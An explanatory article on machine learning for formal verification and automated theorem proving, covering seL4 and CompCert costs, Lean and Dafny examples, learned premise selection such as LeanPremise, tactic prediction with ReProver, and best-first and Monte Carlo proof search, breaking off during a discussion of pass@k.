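# Machine learning for formal verification and proof search, and its relevance to AI safety

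## What does it mean to prove a theorem or a program correct by machine?

Machine learning for formal verification and proof search uses learned models to write proofs that a computer can check. Some of these proofs are of mathematical theorems. Others show that software, circuits or communication protocols meet a written specification, which states precisely what the system must do. Proving this with machine-checked logic is called formal verification. Computers have been proving theorems since the first AI program, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, which could prove 38 theorems of *Principia Mathematica* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, 2024).

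For most of the decades since, people have written formal proofs by hand and computers have checked them. The method works, but it takes so much skilled labour that engineers have reserved it for a few critical systems. Language models may reduce that labour, and they also increase the demand for proof. In *Prediction*, an essay on the economics of verification, Kleppmann (2025) writes that he would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. AI safety researchers also ask whether proofs could constrain AI systems themselves.

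### Testing and proof

Suppose a function takes two 64-bit integers and returns the larger one. It has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a test suite tries perhaps a few thousand of them. A proof covers every pair at once because it treats the inputs as unknowns and relies only on what the code does with them. The proof must show that the code meets a specification, which here requires the result to be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. Without the second condition, a function that always returns the largest 64-bit integer would meet the specification.

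The seL4 microkernel gives some idea of how proof differs from testing in practice. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware. In 2009, seL4's developers proved that its C code follows its specification. Before work on that proof began in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, report that verification then uncovered 144 more. Most were simple mistakes such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the system or opened a security hole. Because student use is not systematic testing, the ratio of 144 to 16 overstates how much proof finds beyond good testing.

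The C compiler CompCert was tested after its correctness had been proved and the proof checked by machine. The seL4 project's page on its proofs quotes the developers of Csmith, a tool that tests compilers on randomly generated programs. They tested CompCert for about six CPU-years and, as of early 2011, had not found a case in which the version then under development produced wrong machine code. CompCert was the only compiler they had tested for which this was true. The seL4 team still keeps its own test suites, because a proof of correct behaviour doesn't cover speed or the assumptions the proof relies on.

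### A short proof in Lean

A proof assistant is software in which people write proofs and which checks each step. Work on Rocq, known until recently as Coq, began in 1984; Isabelle followed in 1986 and Lean in 2013. The Lean proof below follows one that Tanimoto uses in a doctoral course in Rome (*Introduzione alla formalizzazione della matematica in Lean*, 2025).

```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) (a : A) (f : A → B) (g : B → C) : C := by
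  apply g
  apply f
  exact a
```

The first line introduces three propositions, A, B and C, and three named assumptions. Assumption `a` is that A holds, `f` is that A implies B, and `g` is that B implies C. The statement to prove, C, comes after the last colon on that line. For example, A could be "n is divisible by 12", B "n is divisible by 6" and C "n is divisible by 3".

A goal is a statement still to be proved, together with the assumptions available for proving it. A tactic is a command that closes a goal or reduces it to simpler ones. Here the three assumptions stay available throughout, and only the statement changes:

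| Tactic | Goal before | Goal after | Why the step is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `apply g` | C | B | B implies C, so proving B is enough |
| `apply f` | B | A | A implies B, so proving A is enough |
| `exact a` | A | none | A is an assumption |

The proof runs backward, from the conclusion to what is already known. The *Tactics* chapter of the Rocq manual contrasts this with forward reasoning, in which one proves simple facts and then combines them into the theorem, as is usual in ordinary mathematical papers. A tactic can also leave more than one goal. In Lean, `apply And.intro` replaces the goal "A and B" with two goals, one for each half, and the proof must close both. A whole proof is therefore a tree, and Yang and colleagues treat the goals as its nodes and the tactics as its edges.

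Underneath, the tactics build an expression. In the example it is `g (f a)`: feed the proof of A to `f` and the result is a proof of B; feed that to `g` and the result is a proof of C. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, which turns the checking of a proof into type checking, the routine by which a compiler makes sure that a program does not add a number to a word. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, performs this check. A tactic may be thousands of lines long and full of faults, and a language model may have chosen it for no good reason, but if the resulting expression does not have the right type, the kernel rejects it. (The kernel of a proof assistant has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.)

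Trust in a checked proof rests on the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it claims: the kernel, the axioms, the definitions, the specification and, for software, the model of the machine that runs it. The kernel does not check whether a theorem is important. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

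Most proofs build on earlier results. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, held 82,847 definitions and 161,483 theorems when Yang and colleagues counted them in 2024, and any of those theorems could have taken the place of `f` or `g` above. Each new entry saves later authors some work but lengthens the list that they, or a program, must search to find the fact they need.

### Annotated programs

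In a proof assistant the user directs the argument. Another way of working leaves most of the argument to an automatic program. Dafny, a programming language that began at Microsoft Research, and Verus, a verifier for programs in the language Rust, both follow it. The programmer writes code and adds annotations, which state what must hold at certain points. In Dafny, the function that returns the larger of two integers looks like this:

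```
method Max(x: int, y: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= x && m >= y
  ensures m == x || m == y
{
  if x >= y { m := x; } else { m := y; }
}
```

The two lines that begin with `ensures` are the specification. Dafny uses the code and annotations to compute proof obligations, which are formulas whose truth guarantees that the code meets the specification. For the first branch of the `if`, the obligation is that whenever x ≥ y, x ≥ x and x ≥ y both hold, and x equals x or y. Dafny passes this formula to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that automatically decides logical formulas involving arithmetic, arrays and similar theories. The solver looks for integers that would make the formula false. None exist, so the obligation holds, and the programmer did not have to write any proof steps.

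Larger programs require more work from the programmer. Loops need their own annotation, the loop invariant, and on harder formulas the solver may run out of time or give no answer. The programmer then has to guess which extra annotation would help, without the list of remaining goals that Lean displays. In ordinary use of Dafny and Verus, no small kernel re-checks the solver's result, so the trusted base includes both the solver and the program that generates the obligations. Klein and colleagues chose the interactive method for seL4 because it is not limited to particular kinds of property or to systems with a manageable number of states, although it needs human creativity to guide the proof.

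A tool called a hammer combines the two ways of working. It selects library facts likely to help with the current goal, sends them with the goal to automatic provers, and, if one succeeds, rebuilds the proof inside the proof assistant. The kernel checks the rebuilt proof like any other, so the automatic provers stay outside the trusted base. Isabelle's Sledgehammer is the best-known example.

### Finding a proof and checking one

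Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, writes in Asterisk that a proof assistant offers something like a "verify" button. The button reports whether a finished proof is correct, but it does not produce the proof.

The gap between the two tasks is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a prover has 32 candidate tactics at every goal and that the proof is ten steps long. The number of possible sequences is

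32^10 = (2^5)^10 = 2^50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^15.

With 32 choices at each step, trying every ten-step sequence at a thousand sequences a second would take about 36,000 years, while checking the right one takes only ten steps. This estimate is rough. The search could be shorter because Lean rejects many candidates immediately, which rules out many sequences at once, and because a theorem usually has more than one proof. But 32 is a low estimate of the number of choices, since a tactic can take as its argument any theorem in the library, or an expression that the prover has to invent.

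Undecidability also limits automated proof, however fast the computer. In any consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no algorithm can correctly decide for every statement whether it has a proof. No algorithm can answer every question about the behaviour of arbitrary programs either. A prover can still succeed on many statements and give up on others, and a computer can still check a proof that someone has already found.

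Engineers can exploit the asymmetry. A compiler must assign a program's many variables to a processor's few registers, which amounts to colouring a graph so that no two connected nodes share a colour. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy describes how CompCert does this with a routine that he left unproved because it is hard to prove correct. A short program, which he did prove correct, checks each colouring and stops the compilation if two connected nodes share a colour. A fault in the colouring routine can therefore make compilation fail, but it cannot put a bad colouring into the compiled program. Likewise, a language model that proposes proofs to a kernel need not be proved correct, because the kernel checks each proof.

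### What seL4 and CompCert cost

The developers of both systems measured their effort in person-years, where a person-year is the work one person does in a year. Press accounts sometimes report these figures as calendar years. The seL4 correctness proof took about 20 person-years, but the design and proof together took a little over four calendar years, from April 2005 to July 2009.

Klein and colleagues attribute 11 of the 20 person-years to the proof of seL4 itself and about 9 to general tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the microkernel took 2.2 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives about 25 person-years for the whole project, a broader count that includes exploratory work. The project produced 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof script, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The proof left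 out 1,200 lines of start-up code and assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. A later proof, which took about 2 person-years, extended the guarantee from the C code to the compiled binary.

The seL4 proof links three descriptions of the system: an abstract specification of what each system call does, a detailed executable design, and the C code. For each neighbouring pair, the team proved refinement, meaning that the more detailed description allows only behaviour that the more abstract one also allows. The step from specification to design took 8 person-years, and the team spent 80% of that on invariants, facts about the system's data that must hold before and after every call, rather than on refinement itself. One such invariant is that the back links in a doubly linked list point to the right nodes. Any operation in the microkernel might break it, so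 the team had to prove that none does. There were more than 150 invariants, and many depended on one another.

For the same reason, later changes can take a lot of work. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) describes a new kind of access right that altered less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort. Small local optimisations needed only two or three days each. The paper also compares the cost of code and proof together, $362 per line, with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high grade of security certification that has weaker requirements. Verification was cheap by that comparison, but developers never seek such certification for most software.

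CompCert was a smaller project. Leroy reported in 2009 that it took 42,000 lines of Coq and about 3 person-years. The compiler's algorithms make up 14% of those lines and the correctness proof 76%, or more than five lines of proof per line of compiler. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) report in *CompCert* that the development had grown to 100,000 lines and 6 person-years, and they describe the proofs as too large for pencil and paper.

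Kleppmann argues that such projects are rare because, for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and users bear much of the cost of the bugs while the developer would have to pay for the proofs. He adds that perhaps a few hundred people in the world can write proofs of this kind, which he calls a wild guess. The seL4 team expected that, given the tools and experience, a second microkernel would need only 6 person-years of proof, though that is still nearly three times what the first one took to design and write.

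### Where a learned model can help

A model can do some of this work at several points. Premise selection is choosing, from a large library, the few known facts likely to help prove a goal. Mathlib has more than 160,000 theorems, too many for a person or an automatic prover to try. Proof-step prediction is proposing the next tactic or inference from the current goal. If a model could cut the 32 candidates in the earlier example to 4 and still keep a right one among them at every step, the number of sequences would fall from 10^15 to about a million, which would take less than 20 minutes to try at a thousand a second. Proof search is trying and combining candidate steps until every goal is closed. A model can help by estimating which open goals are worth more effort.

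In annotated programs, the corresponding work is writing the loop invariants and intermediate assertions that the solver needs. seL4's developers spent 80% of the effort in their largest proof on invariants, which suggests how much effort could be saved. At all these points, a wrong guess wastes little besides computing time, because the kernel or the solver rejects it.

Models can also draft the specification. A related task is autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical or technical text into a formal language. Automating this step would save less labour than automating the proof, since seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months and its proof took 11 person-years. Errors here are more serious than errors in a proof, because a proof assistant's kernel will accept a correct proof of a mistranslated statement. Kleppmann expects models to help with this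 step too and considers the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable, though he grants that reading and writing formal specifications still takes expertise.

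## How does a model choose relevant facts and the next proof step?

A Lean proof that the greatest common divisor of n and n is n needs a fact from another file: dividing n by n leaves remainder 0. The library's name for this fact is `mod_self`. Partway through the proof, the goal is

gcd((k+1) % (k+1), k+1) = k+1,

where % gives the remainder. A prover must find `mod_self` among tens of thousands of facts, which is premise selection, and then write a tactic that uses it, which is proof-step prediction.

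### Ranking the library

A learned selector works like a search engine. An encoder, which is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, converts the goal into one vector g and each library fact into another vector p. The selector scores each fact by cosine similarity,

sim(g, p) = (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It sorts the facts by score and passes the top k to the prover.

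As an invented example, suppose the encoder maps the goal above to the vector (3, 4) and `mod_self` to (5, 12). Their similarity is (15 + 48) / (5 × 13) ≈ 0.97. If `gcd_zero_left`, the fact that gcd(0, x) = x, has the vector (4, 3), it scores 0.96, and a fact about quaternions at (4, −3) scores 0. With k = 2, the prover receives the two useful facts. Real vectors are longer, with 384 or 768 numbers depending on model size in LeanPremise, a selector for Lean described in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2026).

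Each fact's vector does not depend on the goal, so the selector can compute it once and store it. The selector also only has to rank accessible facts, meaning those that appear earlier in the same file or in a file it imports. In *LeanDojo* (2023), Yang, Swope and colleagues found that this restriction cut the candidates from 130,262 to an average of 33,160.

The usual measure of a selector is recall@k, the share of the needed facts that appear among the top k, averaged over all test goals. If the human proof of one goal used four facts and the top 16 include three of them, recall@16 for that goal is 75%. If a second goal needed two facts and the top 16 include one, its recall is 50%, and the average is 62.5%. The other 13 facts selected for the first goal do not lower the score. This suits a hammer, which can usually find a proof despite useless facts but may fail if an essential one is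 missing. However, a selector gets no credit for facts that would support a different proof from the human one.

### Features before encoders

Earlier selectors compared goals and facts using hand-designed features. *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues, 2024) traces these methods from the first large experiments, which date from 2003 and used the library of the proof assistant Mizar. A feature might be a symbol such as `gcd`, or a subexpression with its variables replaced by their types. Rare features are more informative, so researchers weighted each feature by log(N/m), where N is the number of statements in the library and m is the number that contain the feature. In a library of 100,000 statements, a symbol that occurs in 100 of them gets a weight of 6.9, and an equals sign that occurs in half of them gets 0.7.

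A nearest-neighbour selector finds proved theorems, called neighbours, that share heavily weighted features with the goal, then recommends the facts used in their proofs. It divides each neighbour's similarity to the goal equally among the facts that the neighbour's proof used, and adds up the shares for each fact. If two neighbours have similarities 6 and 3, and their proofs used two and three facts respectively, a fact used in both proofs scores 6/2 + 3/3 = 4. If a fact is itself a neighbour, the selector adds that fact's own similarity to its score.

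Naive Bayes instead estimates the probability that a fact a is useful for a goal with features f₁, …, fₙ:

P(a is useful | f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ P(a is useful) × P(f₁ | a is useful) × … × P(fₙ | a is useful).

All the quantities on the right come from counting. The first is how often past proofs used a, and the others are how often each feature occurred in the goals of those proofs. The method is "naive" because it treats the features as independent.

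Isabelle's Sledgehammer originally selected facts with MePo, which involves no learning. MePo starts with the symbols in the goal and repeatedly adds facts that share symbols with the goal or with facts it has already added, giving more weight to rare symbols.

Nearest-neighbour and naive Bayes selectors have trouble with a new fact because no past proof has used it. Developers worked around this by adding an artificial example for each fact, in which the fact proves itself. DeepMath showed in 2016 that a neural network can score a new fact directly by reading the text of the goal and the fact, although Blaauwbroek and colleagues judge that its gain over the simpler methods was limited.

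### Learning from right and wrong facts

The training examples for an encoder come from proofs that people have already written. A fact that a proof used is a positive example for that proof's goal, and other accessible facts serve as negatives. Contrastive training adjusts the encoder so that each goal lies closer to its positives than to its negatives. For a batch of B goals gᵢ, each with one positive pᵢ, the standard objective is to minimise

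L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(sim(gᵢ, pᵢ)/τ) / ( exp(sim(gᵢ, pᵢ)/τ) + Σ_q exp(sim(gᵢ, q)/τ) ) ],

where q runs over the negatives for gᵢ. (The formula printed by Zhu and colleagues lacks the minus sign and the logarithm, though they describe their loss as a version of this one, which is known as InfoNCE.) The constant τ, which they set to 0.05, controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose the positive scores 0.8 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.5. The fraction in square brackets is then about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the closer negative rises to 0.8 as well, the fraction falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69, so training pushes that negative away.

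LeanPremise processes 256 goals at a time. Each goal contributes one positive and three randomly chosen negatives, and the encoder compares every goal with all 1,024 facts in the batch. Some of these facts are positives for several goals, so Zhu and colleagues exclude from each goal's sum any fact used in that goal's proof, which they call masking.

Random negatives can be too easy to tell apart from the positive. Yang and colleagues noticed that their retriever often returned the wrong fact from the right file, so they drew some negatives from the same file as the positive. This raised recall@10 from 33.1% to 38.4%. They also used a simpler loss, the squared difference between the cosine similarity and a label of 1 for positives or 0 for negatives.

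### LeanPremise and its hammer

Zhu and colleagues built LeanPremise to select facts for LeanHammer, which they present as the first general-purpose hammer for Lean. They extracted 469,965 goals from the proofs of 206,005 theorems. Each goal had an average of 12.45 relevant facts, which gave about 5.8 million training pairs. LeanPremise could choose from 265,348 facts. They trained encoders with 23, 33 and 82 million parameters, and the largest took 6.5 days to train on one graphics card.

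A hammer has to prove the whole goal, so Zhu and colleagues train on each goal paired with all the facts used anywhere in the theorem's proof, including facts that Lean's automation used but that the proof's author didn't name. They also print every fact in a uniform format with full names, and exclude 479 elementary logical facts that are relevant almost everywhere but don't help the hammer.

LeanHammer first calls Aesop, a proof-search tool inside Lean, which tries its built-in rules. If these do not quickly give a short proof, Aesop also tries to apply any of the top 32 facts as a single step. It can also send a goal with the top 16 facts to Lean-auto, which translates them into higher-order logic for an external prover called Zipperposition. If Zipperposition finds a proof, it returns the facts it used. Duper, a weaker prover inside Lean, then uses only those facts to look for a proof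 that the kernel can check.

An extended version of the paper by Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) shows how the hammer proves that y and gcd(x, y) divide each other exactly when y divides x. Aesop splits the theorem into two directions. Zipperposition proves the first from the facts ranked first and sixth. It cannot prove the second from the top 16, but Aesop applies the fact ranked 18th, which reduces the goal to two smaller ones. Zipperposition and Duper close one of them, and the fact ranked fourth closes the other.

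The main test used 500 theorems held out at random from Mathlib. In the last column of the table, a theorem counts as proved if the full pipeline or any of three reduced versions proved it.

| Selector | Recall@32 | Proved, full pipeline | Proved, any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facts supplied | 0% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Random forest | 22.3% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| ReProver's retriever | 38.7% | 12.0% | 22.3% |
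| MePo | 42.1% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| LeanPremise, 82 million parameters | 72.7% | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Facts from the human proof | n/a | 41.0% | 43.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 21% is a relative improvement over MePo, equal to 5.8 percentage points. With 500 theorems, a rate near 30% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the advantage over MePo is probably real, but the differences between the three sizes of LeanPremise could be due to chance. Together, LeanPremise and MePo prove 37.6% of the theorems, so the older method still finds proofs that the neural one misses.

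The results for two of the baselines need careful interpretation. Zhu and colleagues could not easily exclude the test theorems from the random forest's training data, and the random forest ran successfully on only about 200 of those theorems. They retrained ReProver's retriever on their own split, but this retriever learns to find facts for the next tactic rather than the whole proof. The full pipeline proved fewer theorems with the retriever's facts than with none, so a hammer's tolerance for useless facts is limited.

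Zhu and colleagues also removed or simplified parts of the training method and tested the 33-million-parameter model on a separate set of 500 theorems. Simpler data extraction lowered recall@32 from 71.9% to 66.8%, and the share of theorems proved by any version from 37.6% to 35.2%. Without randomly sampled negatives, recall fell much further, to 59.5%, but the share proved fell only to 36.8%. Without masking, recall was 69.6% and the share proved rose to 38.4%, a rise they attribute to noise. Recall is therefore a rough guide to how many theorems a selector will help prove.

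LeanHammer proves 43% of the theorems when given the facts from the human proofs, so better selection alone could not raise its success rate much higher. When Zhu and colleagues gave those facts to the part of the pipeline that relies on Zipperposition, Lean-auto could not translate 21.7% of the theorems, and Zipperposition failed to prove another 43.6%, some of which needed induction or arithmetic. Nearly all the theorems that LeanHammer proves have human proofs of one or two lines, so it is most useful for closing small gaps, which takes 6.6 seconds on average.

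### Predicting the next tactic

A hammer leaves the steps to automatic provers. A language model can instead write the next tactic itself, one piece of text (a token) at a time. If the tactic t consists of tokens t₁, …, tₘ, the model assigns it the probability

p(t | g, R) = p(t₁ | g, R) × p(t₂ | t₁, g, R) × … × p(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁, g, R),

where g is the current goal and R the text of the retrieved facts. Training raises the probability of the tactic that a person wrote at that point. Earlier provers such as GPT-f generated steps without R, so they could use a library fact only if they had memorised its name.

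A library's source code contains the tactics but not the goals between them. LeanDojo runs each proof through Lean and records the goals before and after every tactic. It also records the full name of each fact used and where the library defines it. It extracted 98,734 theorems and 217,776 tactics from Mathlib, and 129,243 of those tactics used at least one library fact. According to *CSLibPremiseBench* (2026), a benchmark of fact retrieval for computer science, *LeanDojo-v2* (2026) has since updated these tools for Lean 4.

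The proof that gcd(n, n) = n gives five training examples, one for each row below. Lean defines gcd by two rules: gcd(0, y) = y, and gcd(x+1, y) = gcd(y % (x+1), x+1).

| Goal before | Tactic | Goals after |
|---|---|---|
| gcd(n, n) = n | `cases n` | gcd(0, 0) = 0 and gcd(k+1, k+1) = k+1 |
| gcd(0, 0) = 0 | `unfold gcd` | none |
| gcd(k+1, k+1) = k+1 | `unfold gcd` | gcd((k+1) % (k+1), k+1) = k+1 |
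| gcd((k+1) % (k+1), k+1) = k+1 | `rewrite mod_self` | gcd(0, k+1) = k+1 |
| gcd(0, k+1) = k+1 | `apply gcd_zero_left` | none |

ReProver, the prover that Yang and colleagues trained on such data in 2023, would handle the fourth row in two stages. First, its retriever encodes the goal and returns the 100 closest accessible facts, which should include `mod_self`. ReProver appends their text to the goal and cuts the result to a fixed length. Second, a 299-million-parameter model generates candidate tactics from this text. If `rewrite mod_self` is one of them, Lean runs it and returns the goal in the fifth row, and ReProver repeats both stages. A search procedure decides which candidates to pursue.

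### Memorised proofs

Mathlib often has several similar theorems in a row. For instance, two neighbouring theorems about quaternions have the same proof, `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can prove the test theorem by repeating the proof it memorised. Yang and colleagues therefore made a second split, in which every test proof uses at least one fact that no training proof uses. Each test set had 2,000 theorems, and the prover had one ten-minute attempt at each theorem.

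| Method | Random split | Split by new facts |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy`, a Lean tactic with no learning | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 writing the tactics | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

ReProver's success rate roughly halved on the second split. Yang and colleagues conclude that random splits had led earlier researchers to overestimate their provers. But memorisation can't explain the whole drop, because `tidy` has no training data to memorise and its rate fell even more steeply. The theorems in the second test set must also be harder.

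Retrieval added 3.6 percentage points on the random split and 3.1 on the split by new facts, meaning facts that the generator has never used in training. The gain was no larger with new facts, which may be because the retriever had trouble with them too. Its recall@10 was 38.4% on the random split and 27.6% on the split by new facts.

LeanPremise's main test also used a random split, so its 33.3% could be inflated in the same way. As a partial check, Zhu and colleagues tested the full pipeline on theorems from six Lean projects outside Mathlib. It proved 14.9% of them with no facts, 20.7% with LeanPremise and 26.1% with the facts from the human proofs. LeanPremise reached 79% of the rate achieved with the human facts, compared with 73% on Mathlib, so memorisation of neighbouring Mathlib proofs is unlikely to account for most of its benefit. The gain varied greatly between projects. The proof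 rate rose from 6% to 24% in one and did not change in another.

It is harder to keep test theorems out of the training data of general language models. Yang and colleagues warn that GPT-4's training data may include many of the test proofs from GitHub, and later models' training data may include more.

### General models with search tools

A general model can now write a whole proof, read Lean's error messages, search the library and try again. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) gives the coding agent Claude Code several search tools, including Loogle, which finds facts that match a pattern. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) also includes Loogle in its software for mathematicians. Because a general model can write its own queries, it is unclear whether a separately designed retriever still adds anything.

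Retrieval can help a lot when the model has few attempts. In *LeanSearch v2*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight rounds of correction on 100 graduate-level algebra problems and changed only the retriever. The model proved 4 problems without retrieval, 16 with the best competing retriever and 20 with LeanSearch v2. The gain over no retrieval is substantial, but the four-problem gap between the two best retrievers is small for a test of this size.

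LeanSearch v2 looks for the facts that a whole proof needs. For example, Mathlib has a result on cyclotomic polynomials that nearly proves that (x^p − 1)/(x − 1) is irreducible for every prime p. That goal doesn't mention cyclotomic polynomials, so a selector that compares wording may miss the result. LeanSearch v2 has a language model sketch a proof in ordinary language and search for each step separately. A second model discards irrelevant results. If the remaining facts can't support the sketch, the first model revises it, up to three times.

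On 69 research-level theorems, this method found 46.1% of the needed groups of interchangeable facts within its top ten results. ReProver's retriever found 5.5% and LeanPremise 4.8%. Gao and colleagues say the gap arises because those two selectors are meant to find facts that advance the current goal. This explanation fits ReProver better than LeanPremise, whose training data pair each goal with the facts from the entire proof. The theorems' difficulty probably matters too, since LeanHammer mostly proves theorems with very short proofs.

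Some useful facts resemble neither the goal nor a sketch of its proof. To find them, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, start from the facts closest to the query and follow Mathlib's references from each fact to those it depends on. They report that this improved pass rates by as much as 40% over the same prover without retrieval, but by at most 10% over an existing retriever, LeanSearch v2.

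Other agents have gained less from library search. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that search helped, but far less than repeated correction and a memory of earlier attempts. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs and proves them correct in Lean, search used more computing time without raising the pass rate. Its developers had added search because early experiments suggested that missing library knowledge was limiting the agent. Proofs about a particular program may depend less on finding the right theorem than proofs in advanced algebra do, though the experiment did not test this.

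Gao and colleagues accept that a strong agent can make up for a weak retriever by rewording its queries, or do without a retriever by proving the missing fact again. A separate retriever is therefore most clearly useful in hammers, whose automatic provers cannot write queries. LeanPremise takes about a second per goal on an ordinary processor and can rank lemmas that the user has just written, which no model could have memorised. For capable agents, retrieval may improve the quality of a proof more than the chance of finding one. Mathlib's maintainers discourage duplicated results, so a proof that re-derives a library fact may pass the kernel's check but still be unsuitable for the library.

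## How does a prover search for a whole proof and learn from what it finds?

A model that proposes several tactics for every goal creates a tree of partial proofs, and most branches never lead to a complete proof, so the prover needs a rule for choosing which branch to extend. It can also train on the proofs it completes, so that it proposes better tactics in its next search.

### The proof tree

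Suppose a model proposes two tactics for the theorem gcd(n, n) = n. One is the split from the earlier proof, into the cases n = 0 and n = k+1. The other swaps the two arguments of gcd, which leaves the goal unchanged. The prover needs only one of these tactics to work, but if it uses the split, it must prove both cases.

A goal is proved when at least one of its tactics succeeds, and a tactic succeeds when every subgoal it leaves is proved. Researchers call this structure an AND–OR tree. A tactic fails if even one subgoal is unprovable, however easy the others are. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, contrast this with chess, where a weak move does not always lose the game. In theorem proving, a tactic often leaves a subgoal that has no proof, and a search can waste much of its budget trying to prove it.

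A prover can work on subgoals separately only if they share no unknowns. To prove that some even number is greater than 3, a tactic may leave the number open as x and produce the subgoals "x is even" and "x > 3". Choosing x = 5 proves "x > 3" but makes "x is even" false. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean prover that keeps such subgoals together in one node and separates only independent ones.

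A proof search can loop when a tactic returns a goal it has already seen, as when it swaps the arguments of gcd(n, n). The prover in *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) discards any tactic that leads back to a goal already on the path from the theorem. In a representative run, this check removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics.

### Best-first search

The simplest useful rule follows the model's own confidence. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, used it in their prover GPT-f. Each open goal g has a cost,

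cost(g) = −[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_d)],

where t₁, …, t_d are the tactics that lead from the theorem to g, and p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to each. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the cheapest goal is the one at the end of the most probable sequence of tactics.

Suppose two tactics with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 lead to goals with scores of 0.69 and 1.61, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. The prover expands the goal with the lower score by sampling tactics for it and running them in the proof assistant. If the best new tactic has probability 0.25, the resulting goal has a score of 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. The goal at 1.61 now has the lowest score, so the prover expands it next.

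GPT-f sampled 32 tactics at each expansion and stopped after 128 expansions. A search therefore tried at most 4,096 tactics.

Each tactic adds to the cost, so the search tends to spread over shallow goals instead of following a long proof to its end. The cost also depends only on the steps already taken. Turning a hard goal into a trivial one does not lower it, and two subgoals of the same tactic have equal costs even if one is much harder.

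### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search adds an estimate of how promising each goal is. The estimate comes from a critic, also called a value function, which developers train alongside the part of the model that proposes tactics. The prover then repeats three steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the theorem, it follows the highest-scoring tactic at each goal until it reaches goals that it has not yet expanded.
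2. **Expansion.** It samples tactics for those goals, runs them and adds the valid ones to the tree.
3. **Backpropagation.** It passes the critic's estimates for those goals back up to the theorem and updates the record of every tactic on the way.

The score of a tactic t is

Q(t) + c P(t) √N / (1 + n(t)).

Q(t) is the average value returned by earlier visits to t. P(t) is the probability that the model gives to t, n(t) is the number of times the search has chosen t, and N is the total number of choices it has made at this goal. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The term with c is large for tactics that have a high P(t) and that the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as n(t) grows, so the results of the search gradually outweigh the model's initial probabilities.

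In an invented example, a goal has two tactics and c = 1. Tactic t₁ has probability 0.7 and leaves two subgoals, and t₂ has probability 0.3 and leaves one. An untried tactic starts with Q = 0.5, as in the method of Lample and colleagues. A visit returns the product of the subgoals' values, which treats their chances of having a proof as independent.

| Visit | N | Score of t₁ | Score of t₂ | Choice | Value returned |
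|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | t₁ | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | t₂ | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.81 | t₂ | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.57 | t₁ | 1 × 0.9 = 0.90 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.60 | t₁ | 1 (proof found) |

The first visit is a tie, so the search takes the more probable tactic, t₁. The critic rates one of its subgoals at only 0.2, so the search switches to t₂. One step deeper, t₂ looks worse, and its average falls to 0.4. On the fourth visit, the score of t₁ is 0.1 + 0.7 × √3 / 2 ≈ 0.71, so the search returns to it. This time, one subgoal of t₁ closes and the other leads to a goal that the critic rates at 0.9. That goal closes on the fifth visit.

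Whether the critic helps depends on the model. Lample and colleagues proved 57.4% of a held-out test set with a critic and 52.2% without one. But BFS-Prover uses a large pretrained model and no critic, and according to Kripner and Straka, its developers argue that simple best-first search can do better in that setting. Nobody has yet shown whether this also holds for provers that have a trained critic and search subgoals separately.

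### Whole proofs and repeated attempts

A language model can also write an entire proof at once and have Lean check it afterwards. Any general model can do this without special search software. However, the model does not receive the remaining goals after each tactic, so it has to predict them, and one mistake can invalidate the whole proof. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) combines whole-proof generation with tree search by adding a generated proof's tactics to a search tree as a path of nodes, from which later attempts can branch off.

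Developers usually give a prover several attempts and report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single theorem, if each attempt succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

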